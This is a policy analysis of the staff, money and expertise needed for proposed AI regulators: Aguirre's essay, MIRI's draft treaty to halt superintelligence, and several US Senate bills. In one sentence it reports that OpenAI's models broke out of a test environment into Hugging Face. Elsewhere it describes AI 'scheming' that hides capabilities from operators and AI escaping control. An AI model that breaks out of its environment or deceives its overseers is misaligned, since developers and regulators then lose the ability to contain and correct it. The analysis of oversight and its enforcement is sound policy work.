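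RT-3 is stricter because it requires a guarantee. In Keep the Future Human's chapter *Engineering the future*, this means a probability together with a reason to believe it, as in other industries where failures can kill people. Aguirre argues that nobody can predict the behaviour of today's general AI, even in principle. If he is right, few developers could offer such a guarantee, and the regulator could refuse most RT-3 applications without a long review. The regulator would need far more specialists once developers began to submit serious mathematical proofs.

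### What Aguirre gives for staff, money, skills and time

Neither the essay nor its notes and appendixes give a headcount for the US regulator or the international agency. Aguirre asks for "effective and empowered government agencies" and names the FAA and the FDA, the US agencies for aviation and medicines, as models. He calls both imperfect but vital, and doesn't mention how many people they employ.

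Aguirre also proposes no budget or fee for the regulator. He does want a major government programme to develop chip security and the infrastructure to manage it, building on US support for chip manufacturing and on export controls. The programme would be part of an "Apollo project" for trustworthy AI. Elsewhere he puts the cost of the original Apollo programme at about $250 billion in 2020 dollars, but only to show how much companies are spending on AI.

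Keep the Future Human gets the grade "source named" for expertise. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body, would write the standard for counting compute, and independent auditors would help assess safety cases. Aguirre also thinks AI tools could help people govern AI. However, he sets no qualifications for the regulator's own staff and doesn't say where it would find the engineers to audit governors or investigate breaches.

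Aguirre is most definite about time, setting a one-year deadline for registration and the first chip rules. This counts as sized, if that grade can cover deadlines. He argues that lawmakers could clarify liability immediately, but that large-scale regulation might take longer than the pace of AI allows, noting that the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to taking effect. He calls introducing compute limits quickly "quite challenging" but achievable. He also describes current governance structures as slow and often captured by special interests, which makes a one-year deadline look optimistic.

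### Using an existing agency

Aguirre would let an existing agency start the registration scheme, while the later safety regulator would "probably" be new. An existing agency already has offices, lawyers and a payroll, so the government wouldn't have to wait for Congress to create one. But the agency would still need more people and money for the additional work.

A likely candidate is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls on chips. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports location checks, claims that the bureau cannot keep up with chip smuggling without help from technology. It cites a Financial Times report that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of Nvidia's AI chips into China in three months of 2025. The claim partly supports Aguirre, since chips that report their location should make smuggling easier to detect. But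 the bureau would then have more cases to investigate, and it would also have to run the register of training runs.

Another US bill, H.R. 7003, would let the bureau hire up to 25 experts. CBO estimates that the experts and the reports the bill requires would cost $45 million from 2026 to 2031, or about $10 million in a typical full year. That comes to at most $400,000 a year for each expert. The amount is small for a federal department, but Congress would have to appropriate it, because an executive order cannot. If a president ordered the bureau to start Aguirre's register now, the bureau would have to take staff off export cases or wait for Congress to fund new staff.

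## Chip inspections and research limits in MIRI's proposed halt agreement

Aguirre expects chips to report on their own use, at first with the help of software updates. Scher and colleagues think a determined government could defeat such controls on today's chips, and note that an owner could decline the update. Their draft agreement, which MIRI published in November 2025, therefore relies on people to do most of the checking until better chips exist.

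Countries that join the agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval beforehand and monitoring throughout, while smaller runs would need neither. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the upper limit, and anyone can download many of them. A separate rule would therefore forbid using more than 10^23 FLOP to train older models further.

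Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed this limit. Under fairly optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. An owner with fewer chips than the limit could therefore train a model that needs approval without anyone noticing, but could hardly train a forbidden one. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so inspectors would have to cover many more organisations than the few companies that train the largest models.

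### Who does each job

The Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would keep the register of chips, set technical rules and coordinate inspections. Scher and colleagues leave intelligence gathering to national agencies, because they expect every government to want to know whether a rival is building superintelligence. The US and China would also each run an independent verification effort, and the technical body would have to share everything it learns with both.

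| Job | Who mainly does it | Who else takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Finding existing clusters | Domestic police and regulators | Intelligence agencies and international inspectors, who check that nothing is missing |
| Tracking new chips | Inspectors at factories, coordinated by the technical body | The Executive Council, which approves transfers of chip-making equipment |
| Checking how chips are used | Inspectors at declared facilities, coordinated by the technical body | Data centre operators, who declare what their chips are doing |
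| Approving training runs | US and Chinese inspectors at the site | The technical body, which reviews code and data and keeps a list of permitted methods |
| Policing research | A domestic agency in each country | US and Chinese interviewers and auditors |
| Responding to violations | National governments, including their armed forces | The Executive Council, which judges disputes and reviews the use of force |

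Under this arrangement, the technical body does not have to hire most of the workforce itself. But much of the plan then depends on people who already work for the American and Chinese governments and whose managers have other work for them.

### Finding existing chips

Governments would first require everyone who owns a large enough cluster to report it. Domestic officials would compare the reports with sales records from chip makers, server companies and distributors. They could also interview the technicians who build data centres, offer to buy chips from their owners, and run sting operations against smugglers.

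Intelligence agencies would look for clusters that other countries had missed or hidden. An H100 uses about as much power as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them needs as much electricity as a small city. Satellites can detect the power lines and the heat. Aluminium smelters need similar amounts of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every smelter to check that none has become a data centre.

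Small clusters are much harder to find. The authors think intelligence services can probably find sites with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Sales records are also of limited use for finding smuggled chips, and they estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), a talk on an earlier draft, Scher called it "unclear" whether governments could find the smaller data centres. He hoped that most owners would be companies that obey the law or employ someone willing to report them.

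Appendix D of the agreement contains a timetable for the search. Monitoring would begin on the first day for all clusters above 10,000 H100s, by day 10 for those above 1,000, and by day 100 for those above 100. The remaining clusters, down to 16 H100s, would take until the second year. Most of the world's AI chips are in relatively few facilities, so officials would register most chips early even though they would reach most clusters later.

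Article V of the agreement gives each country 120 days to locate, list and consolidate every cluster above 16 H100s, but the appendix allows about two years for the smallest ones. If the appendix is right, many countries would break the agreement after four months only because their police had not finished. The notes on Article V mention a staged deadline as an alternative, which would fit the appendix's timetable better.

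On the agreement's first day, domestic and international personnel would go to all the major data centres to stop anyone from removing chips, while aircraft watched for suspicious activity. Governments would need to have recruited and trained these people beforehand, and each country would need to have agreed which foreigners to admit. The appendix lists training among the preparations but doesn't say how many people would be trained.

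After that, owners of clusters below 1,000 H100s would have to move them into larger facilities, although they could keep using them over the internet. International inspectors would accompany the major transfers. A country might have to build more data centre space before it could consolidate all its clusters.

### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. Scher estimated in his talk that about three factories produce the main processors for all of these chips, though he called the figure speculative. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory through testing and assembly to installation in a declared data centre. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

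Most of the relevant chips are made in Taiwan, whose disputed status makes it harder for it to join any treaty. Scher and colleagues point to an existing solution, in which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under a three-way arrangement with the United States. China also has an emerging chip industry, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

Once chips leave the factory, countries would have to update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, which the technical body would have to approve. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed. Read literally, these rules would require a data centre to get approval before sending a faulty chip away for repair. The technical body would presumably approve such routine transfers in bulk, but it would still need enough clerks to notice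 when a chip did not come back.

### Inspectors' continuing access to data centres

Once the chips are in declared facilities, inspectors have to confirm that nobody is using them for forbidden training. The agreement calls for continuous verification at every declared site, through some mixture of resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Occasional visits would not be enough because, by MIRI's figures, 100,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in under three hours, and 10,000 could do it in little more than a day.

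Inspectors would mostly need to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). One method is to limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. In a typical large training run, each group processes different data, and the groups exchange large updates after every step. During inference, groups exchange much less data. Slow connections would therefore make a large training run very inefficient while leaving inference mostly unaffected. Inspectors could also rerun a small part of a declared workload on other chips and compare the results.

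Neither method is ready for a state that is trying to cheat. Scher described the research on checking chip use as early-stage, and noted that better ways to train a model across distant sites could weaken the limit on connections. The technical body would have to keep improving its methods, so it would need its own engineers and laboratories as well as inspectors in data centres.

Secure controls built into chips could eventually replace many of the inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that engineers would need two to five years to develop these controls, and they hope that fitting them to existing chips would take another one or two years. On those figures, governments would need to keep inspectors on site for about three to seven years.

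The agreement allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sites that belong to armed forces and intelligence agencies. That might be the only way to get governments to sign, but it would weaken inspection where a secret government project is most likely.

### Approving a training run

A university laboratory with 24 H100s in a declared facility might want to train a medical model with 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which would take about ten days. Its government would first have to report the run to the technical body and supply all the code, all the training data and an estimate of the FLOP. To protect patients' records, the technical body's staff could examine the data under supervision.

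US and Chinese inspectors would then visit the facility to check that the code used only techniques from the technical body's whitelist, and both sides would have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model, order a pause if it saw worrying abilities, and test the model afterwards. Scher and colleagues set no deadline for approval, so the laboratory might wait much longer than the ten days the training takes.

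The technical body may presume approval for whole categories of harmless work, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and may allow some runs above 10^24 FLOP. But someone has to define each category and notice when a developer calls a general-purpose model a medical one.

Checking training methods probably takes the most skill. A new technique may differ from an approved one by a few lines of code, and inspectors have to spot the difference because a new technique would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. Only people who know the field well could do this reliably. The US and China would each need enough of them to visit sites all over the world, because neither could rely on the other's inspectors.

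### Policing research

To keep better algorithms from undermining the limits on computing power, the agreement restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable, reduce the computing power it needs or help developers escape monitoring. It also restricts work on better AI chips. The technical body would classify each restricted topic as either "Controlled", which researchers could keep studying under supervision, or "Banned".

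In each country, a domestic agency would stay in touch with researchers, explain the rules and punish violations. The US and China would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track their employment, and place auditors in organisations that seemed especially risky.

The size of this job depends on whom the agencies need to watch. In the main text of their paper, Scher and colleagues say that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research. Their notes on Article IX contain several estimates:

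| Group | Estimated size |
|---|---|
| People critical to developing the most advanced models | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | About 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | About 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

The estimate of 5,000 is rough. It starts with the 2,708 contributors named in papers and announcements for six models, then adds an allowance for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that do not publish comparable lists. An agency could plausibly interview 5,000 people every year, but not everyone who has taken a machine-learning course, some of whom could learn to do restricted research.

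The authors also admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might work on a different approach to AI without anyone noticing. Scher said in his talk that the research ban looked hard to check, and he called this one of the plan's weak points. Interviews are an imperfect remedy because a researcher's government may send an observer, and a researcher working on a secret state project would be unlikely to admit it in front of that person.

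Whistleblowers could fill some of this gap. The technical body would run confidential reporting channels. Countries would have to void any contract that stopped someone from reporting a violation, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher and colleagues cite a 1992 US law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Protecting whistleblowers is cheap compared with searching for small research groups, but it requires investigators to separate real reports from mistaken or malicious ones.

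### Challenge inspections, sanctions and force

A country that suspects a hidden site can ask for a challenge inspection. If the Executive Council agrees, the host has 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and officials from another country may search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. The host and the requesting country must both accept the inspectors. Each country can face at most 20 of these inspections a year.

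The council, which initially consists of the US and China, can approve an inspection only by consensus. The text contains no exception for a member under suspicion, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The other country's independent verification effort would still provide some protection, since it would keep watching by satellite and other means, but that country could not insist on entering a building.

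For other violations, the council could demand more monitoring, require a country to give up chips or call for sanctions. If diplomacy and sanctions failed, or in an emergency, countries could sabotage a project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. Scher and colleagues cite precedents including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

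Several governments already have the forces to attack a banned AI project, but they would need reliable evidence of where it was and what it was doing. That evidence would come from inspectors and intelligence officers, and the plan doesn't specify how many there would be. Bombing the wrong building because of a mistaken report could easily end the agreement.

### What the appendices give for staff, money and expertise

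Neither the agreement nor its appendices give a number of inspectors, a budget or a hiring target. The limit of 20 challenge inspections is a legal maximum, not an estimate of how many the agreement would need.

The agreement gets the grade "source named" for staff because Scher and colleagues assign the jobs to national inspectors, police and intelligence agencies. It gets the same grade for money. Members of the Executive Council would pay for the technical body, so at first the US and China would cover its entire regular budget. They would have to adopt that budget by consensus, so either could leave the technical body without money by refusing to agree. National governments would bear other costs, including their own inspectors, payments to chip owners and perhaps subsidised electricity for people who hand over their chips.

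The proposal leaves governments to estimate how much expertise they will need. Appendix B recommends that they invest in education and recruitment, look for experts in neighbouring fields, and identify the gaps between the skills they have and the skills they will need. A halt might make recruitment easier than a licensing regime would, because it would put many AI researchers out of work. The authors mention the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. Some of the unemployed AI researchers could presumably become inspectors.

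MIRI's proposal gives more figures for its precedents than for its own plan. The IAEA monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities using more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. Inspectors carried out hundreds of visits in the first few years of START I, a nuclear arms treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991 and that took effect in 1994. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. This is the closest the proposal comes to a staffing ratio, but MIRI cites it only to show that governments already watch private facilities continuously. MIRI also cautions that a precedent shows an arrangement is feasible without showing that it will work for AI.

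### Building capacity in stages

Appendix C describes a slower route to the same agreement, in six stages. The authors call it a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

In the first stage, the US and China would begin to track chips and research at home, share limited information and pay for early work on verification methods. In the second, they would tell each other about their most important AI systems once a year and give notice of major training runs, and other countries would start making voluntary disclosures. The third stage would include joint tests of the methods for checking chip use, while negotiators work out the limits. The full halt would begin only in the fourth stage. The last two stages would be for solving the problems of superintelligence and then building it safely.

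This order would help with capacity because officials could practise on voluntary declarations, where missing a cluster would be embarrassing but would not break a treaty. American and Chinese engineers could find out which methods work before either government had to depend on them. By the time the agreement took effect, domestic authorities should already know where clusters above 1,000 H100s are, which would make the targets for the first ten days much more realistic.

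But the stages have no dates, budgets or staffing targets. A government could complete the first stage with five people or with a large new agency. Delay would also make the regulators' job bigger, because companies would install more chips and better algorithms would let smaller clusters train dangerous models.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for faster action. It advises against smaller steps that would let AI development continue for now, because its authors think the situation is already out of hand. Governments that followed this advice would have to build their inspectorates and enforce the halt at the same time.

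### Differences between the versions

The draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and MIRI's agreement use nearly the same definitions and the same limit of 16 H100s, but they would create very different institutions. The book's draft would set up an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all member countries and a 15-member council, on which the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have guaranteed seats. A simple majority could approve a challenge inspection, so neither the US nor China could block one alone.

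Article III of the book's draft would also spread the cost across all members, using a scale based on the one the United Nations uses. This gets the grade "source named" for money, as MIRI's agreement does, but the source is more secure because no single country could block the budget. But a new agency with a large membership would probably take longer to set up than an agreement between two governments that already have inspectors and satellites.

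Scher's talk in August 2025 also described an international agency, but with a limit of eight H100s. MIRI's November proposal doubled that limit and moved most of the checking to the US and China. Both changes reduce the staff an international body would need, although the second mainly shifts the work to national governments.

The 2026 versions change little. The conference paper by Scher and colleagues keeps the same limits and the same estimate of how many people could do the restricted research, and refers readers to the 2025 paper for the appendices. MIRI's summary repeats the limits and the staged path but adds no figure for staff or money.

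### Whether the plan would be "technically sufficient"

Scher and colleagues believe that their proposal would be "technically sufficient" to prevent superintelligence if governments implemented it today, but that advances in AI could make it less effective. Implementing the agreement requires having trained people watching the data centres, which would take longer to arrange than signing it.

For declared chips, the claim is fairly convincing even if inspectors are scarce. If the technical body cannot verify what a cluster is doing, the owner must switch it off. Factories that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips, and a training run cannot start without approval. Confirming that a machine is off takes much less skill than working out what it is computing, so a shortage of experts would mainly hurt people who want to use AI for permitted purposes.

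Under that protection, if the US and China had enough inspectors for only half of their large data centres, the other half would have to shut down, along with the services that run on them. Businesses and voters would press for exceptions within days. The agreement would still be technically sufficient, but governments might not keep to it for long.

No such fallback exists for undeclared chips. For the claim to be true of them, the US and China must already know a good deal about each other's data centres, domestic police must be able to trace smuggled chips, and trained inspectors must be ready to travel on the first day. MIRI's doubts about clusters below 1,000 H100s suggest that this capacity is incomplete. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could exceed the training limit in about 12 days. One such run would probably not produce superintelligence, since developers have already trained larger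 models, but it would show that a determined group could carry out many more.

The research ban needs capacity that mostly does not exist yet. Each country would need an agency that knows the country's AI researchers personally and can tell restricted work from harmless work. The US and China would need interviewers and auditors expert enough to question a leading researcher. Switching off data centres would slow the research, because most new methods need large experiments, but it would not stop someone from developing an idea on paper or on a small cluster.

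The claim also depends on what existing AI can do. The authors focus on training because, as of August 2025, they thought running existing models would not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. If a finished model could do a substantial share of AI research, inspectors would also have to monitor how people used it, and the authors say it is unclear how difficult that would be. The 2026 conference paper repeats the claim of sufficiency without revisiting that judgement, although models have become more capable since then.

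## Oversight bodies in US Senate frameworks and bills

MIRI's agreement would leave each government to pay for its own inspectors and auditors. In the United States, Congress would decide that funding, and senators have proposed oversight bodies for advanced AI since 2023. One of their bills sets a budget and hiring rules, but another, which its sponsors tried to bring to a vote in September 2026, doesn't specify staff numbers or funding.

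### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley announced a five-paragraph framework in 2023, which AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, reproduces in full as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). An independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and companies whose models serve high-risk purposes, such as facial recognition. The second group could be much larger than the first, and the framework has no compute threshold to limit either.

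To get a licence, a developer would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants. It would also keep a public database of models and incidents, and report on the economic effects of AI, including on employment. It would need economists for these reports and staff with different expertise for the audits.

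The only requirement for the body's personnel is that they follow strong conflict-of-interest rules, to prevent companies from capturing their regulator. These rules are sensible but would probably make hiring harder, because experts from AI companies might have to sell shares or accept limits on returning to industry.

The senators suggest that Congress consider letting state attorneys general enforce the rules too, which might supply some lawyers. Otherwise, they don't say where the staff, money or expertise would come from.

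### Four possible homes for a licensing body

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King sent colleagues a narrower proposal, the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). It covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times ControlAI's threshold for a training licence. Developers would have to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons.

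Developers would notify the oversight body before a training run and get a licence before releasing the model. Licences would come in tiers. A low-risk model might be licensed for open release, so anyone could download it, while a riskier one might be licensed only for customers the developer had vetted. Companies that sell or rent out large amounts of computing power would report big purchases and check who their customers were.

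The four senators gave Congress a choice of homes for this body:

- A committee of existing agencies, modelled on CFIUS.
- The Commerce Department, which could use NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security.
- The Energy Department, which has experience with supercomputers and classified information and oversees the national laboratories.
- A new agency.

Wherever the oversight body was housed, it would need "skilled AI scientists and engineers" and specialists in fields such as biosecurity and nuclear security. Other agencies could lend the specialists, but the framework doesn't identify a source for the AI scientists, who are the hardest to recruit, and it doesn't specify funding.

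### An office with a budget and hiring rules

Romney introduced a bill based on this framework on 19 December 2024, with the other three senators and Maggie Hassan as co-sponsors. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), or S. 5616, adopts the second option and would give the Commerce Department 180 days to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, led by a new under secretary with experience in national security.

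The bill drops licensing. The office would design an evaluation, which the developer would run on its own model before release and submit the results. The under secretary could review the results but wouldn't have to. A review could take up to 90 days. If it found that the developer had not done enough about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks, the under secretary could forbid the release. The developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, each with a 90-day limit.

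An understaffed office would mostly inconvenience companies under the April framework but mostly benefit them under S. 5616. If two developers submitted results in the same month and the office had reviewers for only one, the second developer would have to wait for a licence under the framework. Under the bill, the office could let the second model through without a review. The bill also does not expressly forbid a release while a review is under way, although the Secretary could set timelines by regulation.

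The office would also keep a register of data centres capable of 10^20 operations per second, about the speed of 100,000 H100s, and owners would have to report where these data centres are. The register would be short, since the threshold is a thousand times higher than ControlAI's licensing limit. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud companies would have to check their foreign customers. Penalties would include fines of up to $1 million a day and up to ten years in prison for anyone who knowingly releases a forbidden model.

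Eight named agencies, including the Energy Department and the National Security Agency, would each have to lend the office at least one employee for at least a year. The under secretary could also hire up to 50 people outside the ordinary civil-service rules, which would make it possible to choose them faster, pay them more and dismiss them more easily. The limit of 50 applies only to these special hires, and the office could also recruit in the normal way. The staff must include experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics.

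Section 10 of the bill authorises $50 million for the office but does not specify how many years the money should cover. CBO's estimate for H.R. 7003, the export-control bill in Aguirre's case, implies a cost of at most $400,000 a year per expert. At that rate, 50 special hires would use up the $50 million in two and a half years, even if the office spent nothing on other staff or computing power.

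The timetable is also tight. Within a year of enactment, the office would have to issue the evaluation, a rubric for judging results, standards for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and customer checks, reporting procedures, and regulations. If Commerce used all of its 180 days to set up the office, the new staff would have about six months to do this, and the Senate might still be deciding during that time whether to confirm the under secretary.

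None of this took effect. AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* lists no action on the bill after its introduction, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

### S. 2938 and the Energy Department

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their own bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), on 29 September 2025. It contains no licensing regime either. It would set up a testing programme at the Energy Department, which would use the results to recommend permanent rules to Congress.

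Under the definitions in Section 3, anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies a system trained with more than 10^26 operations has to take part in the programme. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a law approving it. This makes the programme's workload hard to control. As algorithms improve, developers will need less computing power to match today's 10^26 models, and the department could not lower the threshold on its own to keep such models in the programme.

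The same section lists the incidents that testers should look for. Some are technical, such as "scheming", where an AI system deceives its operators, for example by hiding what it can do. Others are harms to civil liberties, economic competition and "healthy labor markets". Laboratory tests cannot show how a model will affect the labour market, so the department would need economists and lawyers as well as engineers.

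Section 4 requires developers to take part and to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on request. Developers may not release a system unless they have complied. Breaking either rule carries a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum, whereas under S. 5616 the Commerce office could charge at most $1 million a day.

But a developer that has taken part and supplied the material may release its model even if the tests went badly. *Review* (2025), on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, points out that the Energy Department would get no power to regulate these systems. It still calls the arrangement a "de facto regulatory scheme" because of the compulsory disclosure and the fines, and expects it to become an active one. It also notes that the bill provides no new funding.

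Before the department could test a model whose weights it had requested, it would need a secure place to keep them and enough chips to run them. Weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and a foreign intelligence service would try to steal them.

Section 5 gives the department 90 days to establish the programme, half the time that Commerce would have had. The programme must then:

- offer standardised, classified tests
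- use methods at least as strong as real attempts to get round a model's safeguards, including red teams as skilled as "sophisticated malicious actors"
- arrange classified assessments by outside experts, where feasible
- give each developer a report on its results
- recommend ways to contain dangerous systems
- inform new standards and regulations
- help Congress judge whether AI systems could become superintelligent or escape control
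- propose ways for the government to prevent or manage superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation.

The clause on red teams comes closest to a staffing requirement, and it sets a very high standard. People who can attack a system as well as a hostile state's hackers usually already work at AI companies, security firms or intelligence agencies. Because the tests are classified, most of these people would also need security clearances, which can take months. The department could borrow people who already have clearances, but that would take them away from their current work. S. 2938 has neither the hiring exemptions nor the compulsory staff loans in Romney's bill.

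Individual tests have no deadline. A developer that has handed over its weights and waited three months could reasonably argue that it has complied and may release the model. Officials could reply that taking part includes waiting for the result. Such disputes would be common unless the programme had enough staff to return results quickly.

### The plan due after 360 days

Section 5 of S. 2938 also gives the Energy Department 360 days to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight. If the department took the full 90 days to set up the programme, it would have 270 days to run the tests, learn from them and write the plan. The plan must recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, so it could revive the licensing regime the two senators proposed in 2023. It must also cover automatic monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. The department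 would update the plan at least once a year, and the testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

In the plan, the Secretary must suggest any changes to oversight "or resourcing" that a permanent framework may need, such as a new office, a new agency or additional funding. The plan doesn't have to include any numbers, so a Secretary who wrote that the framework would need "a new office and suitable funding" would probably have complied.

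The testing programme's money, staff and expertise are therefore all graded "unspecified". S. 2938 doesn't say who in the Energy Department would do the testing, whereas ControlAI at least named an institute whose staff already test AI models. The department's 17 national laboratories arguably justify "source named", since they employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers according to the *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 Senate bill, but S. 2938 never mentions them. The permanent framework is graded "deferred", because S. 2938 gives a department and a date for working out what the framework needs.

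| Text | Body | Staff | Money | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | New independent body | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Romney group's framework, 2024 | One of four options | Source named: other agencies, for some specialists | Unspecified | Source named: other agencies, but not for AI |
| S. 5616, 2024 | Office in the Commerce Department | Sized: up to 50 special hires and at least eight borrowed staff | Sized: $50 million authorised | Source named: borrowed staff, plus a list of required fields |
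| S. 2938, testing programme, 2025 | Programme in the Energy Department | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| S. 2938, permanent framework | For the Energy Department to recommend | Deferred | Deferred | Deferred |

None of the four texts includes a user fee. The fines could not fund the oversight bodies either, because federal agencies normally have to pass fines to the Treasury unless a law lets them keep the money.

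### A supporter's review of the bill

In MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a researcher at the institute who supports stricter rules calls the bill "a great first step" and suggests two main improvements. First, the plan for permanent oversight should explain how the US would prevent anyone from building superintelligence abroad, probably through international agreements. Second, developers should have to disclose what they are doing before they begin training a system or use it internally, since a superintelligent system could be dangerous before its release.

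The second suggestion looks stronger after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from inside a test environment. The bill forbids only releases outside the developer's custody. It may cover a little more than the reviewer suggests, because its definition of a developer includes a company taking steps to start a training run. The Secretary can ask any covered developer for information, but someone at the department would have to know about the run and think to ask.

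The review doesn't mention funding or staff. It lists "technical capacity to assess AI capabilities and risks" among the foundations the bill would lay, but doesn't discuss where that capacity would come from. The MIRI reviewer's two additions would both increase the work, because monitoring training and internal use means following a developer's projects for months, and checking on other countries takes intelligence analysts and diplomats.

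### Senate proposals in 2026

S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it. LegisLetter's bill tracker, *S. 2938*, still listed the referral as the latest action in June 2026. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote in September, citing "rogue AI agent swarms" and arguing that industry-led evaluations are not enough.

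One obstacle may be that the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, is working on a different bill with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a senior Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. The senators have also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026).

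The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September, though Semafor reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on a draft. According to Stan, the main dispute is over who runs the safety tests, which will largely determine how big the regulator has to be. If government experts test the models, the regulator needs staff as skilled as the developers' own testers. If companies run the tests and submit evidence, a smaller staff could review the documents, but they would need enough expertise to spot misleading ones.

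Other proposals are at an earlier stage or have a different aim:

- Bernie Sanders announced on 3 September that he would introduce a permanent ban on superintelligence, with Representative Greg Casar, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).
- Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which PYMNTS covered in *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026).
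- Hawley said on 30 September that he would also propose making companies liable for harm done by AI agents they design recklessly (MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). That would leave more of the work to courts and prosecutors.
- Maria Cantwell published a framework on 7 October. NIST would write safety standards, and independent auditors would check that developers met them before releasing a model (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*).

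In the House, the Frontier Act would make greater use of auditors. According to WLRN, a new under secretary of commerce would license private organisations to assess AI companies. The government would then have to judge a few auditors instead of every model. It would still need its own experts, because the commerce secretary could restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk" and would be unlikely to do so on an auditor's word alone.

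Senators left for the pre-election recess without advancing a broad AI package, MeriTalk notes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats then won majorities in both chambers in the November midterms, including 56 of the 100 Senate seats. It adds that the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear. Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee from 2021 to 2025, could return as chair in the new Congress. Any bill, including S. 2938, will lapse if it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

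Groups that want regulation have not pressed the senators on the regulator's capacity. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other organisations said that, at a minimum, a federal law should require binding government safety standards and independent expert evaluation of advanced models, and leave states free to pass stricter laws. They did not include the regulator's budget or staff in this minimum, though independent evaluation depends on having enough qualified evaluators.

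### When a bill gets a cost estimate

An authorisation of appropriations only permits funding. Separate appropriations committees write the annual spending laws that provide the money. These committees can also fund a programme whose law names no sum, because ordering an agency to do something normally implies permission to pay for it.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has to estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves. It sometimes gives lawmakers informal figures earlier, but it seldom publishes them. If a bill authorises a specific sum, CBO generally estimates how quickly the agency would spend it. If the bill names no sum, CBO uses the required tasks and the cost of similar programmes to estimate what the agency would need.

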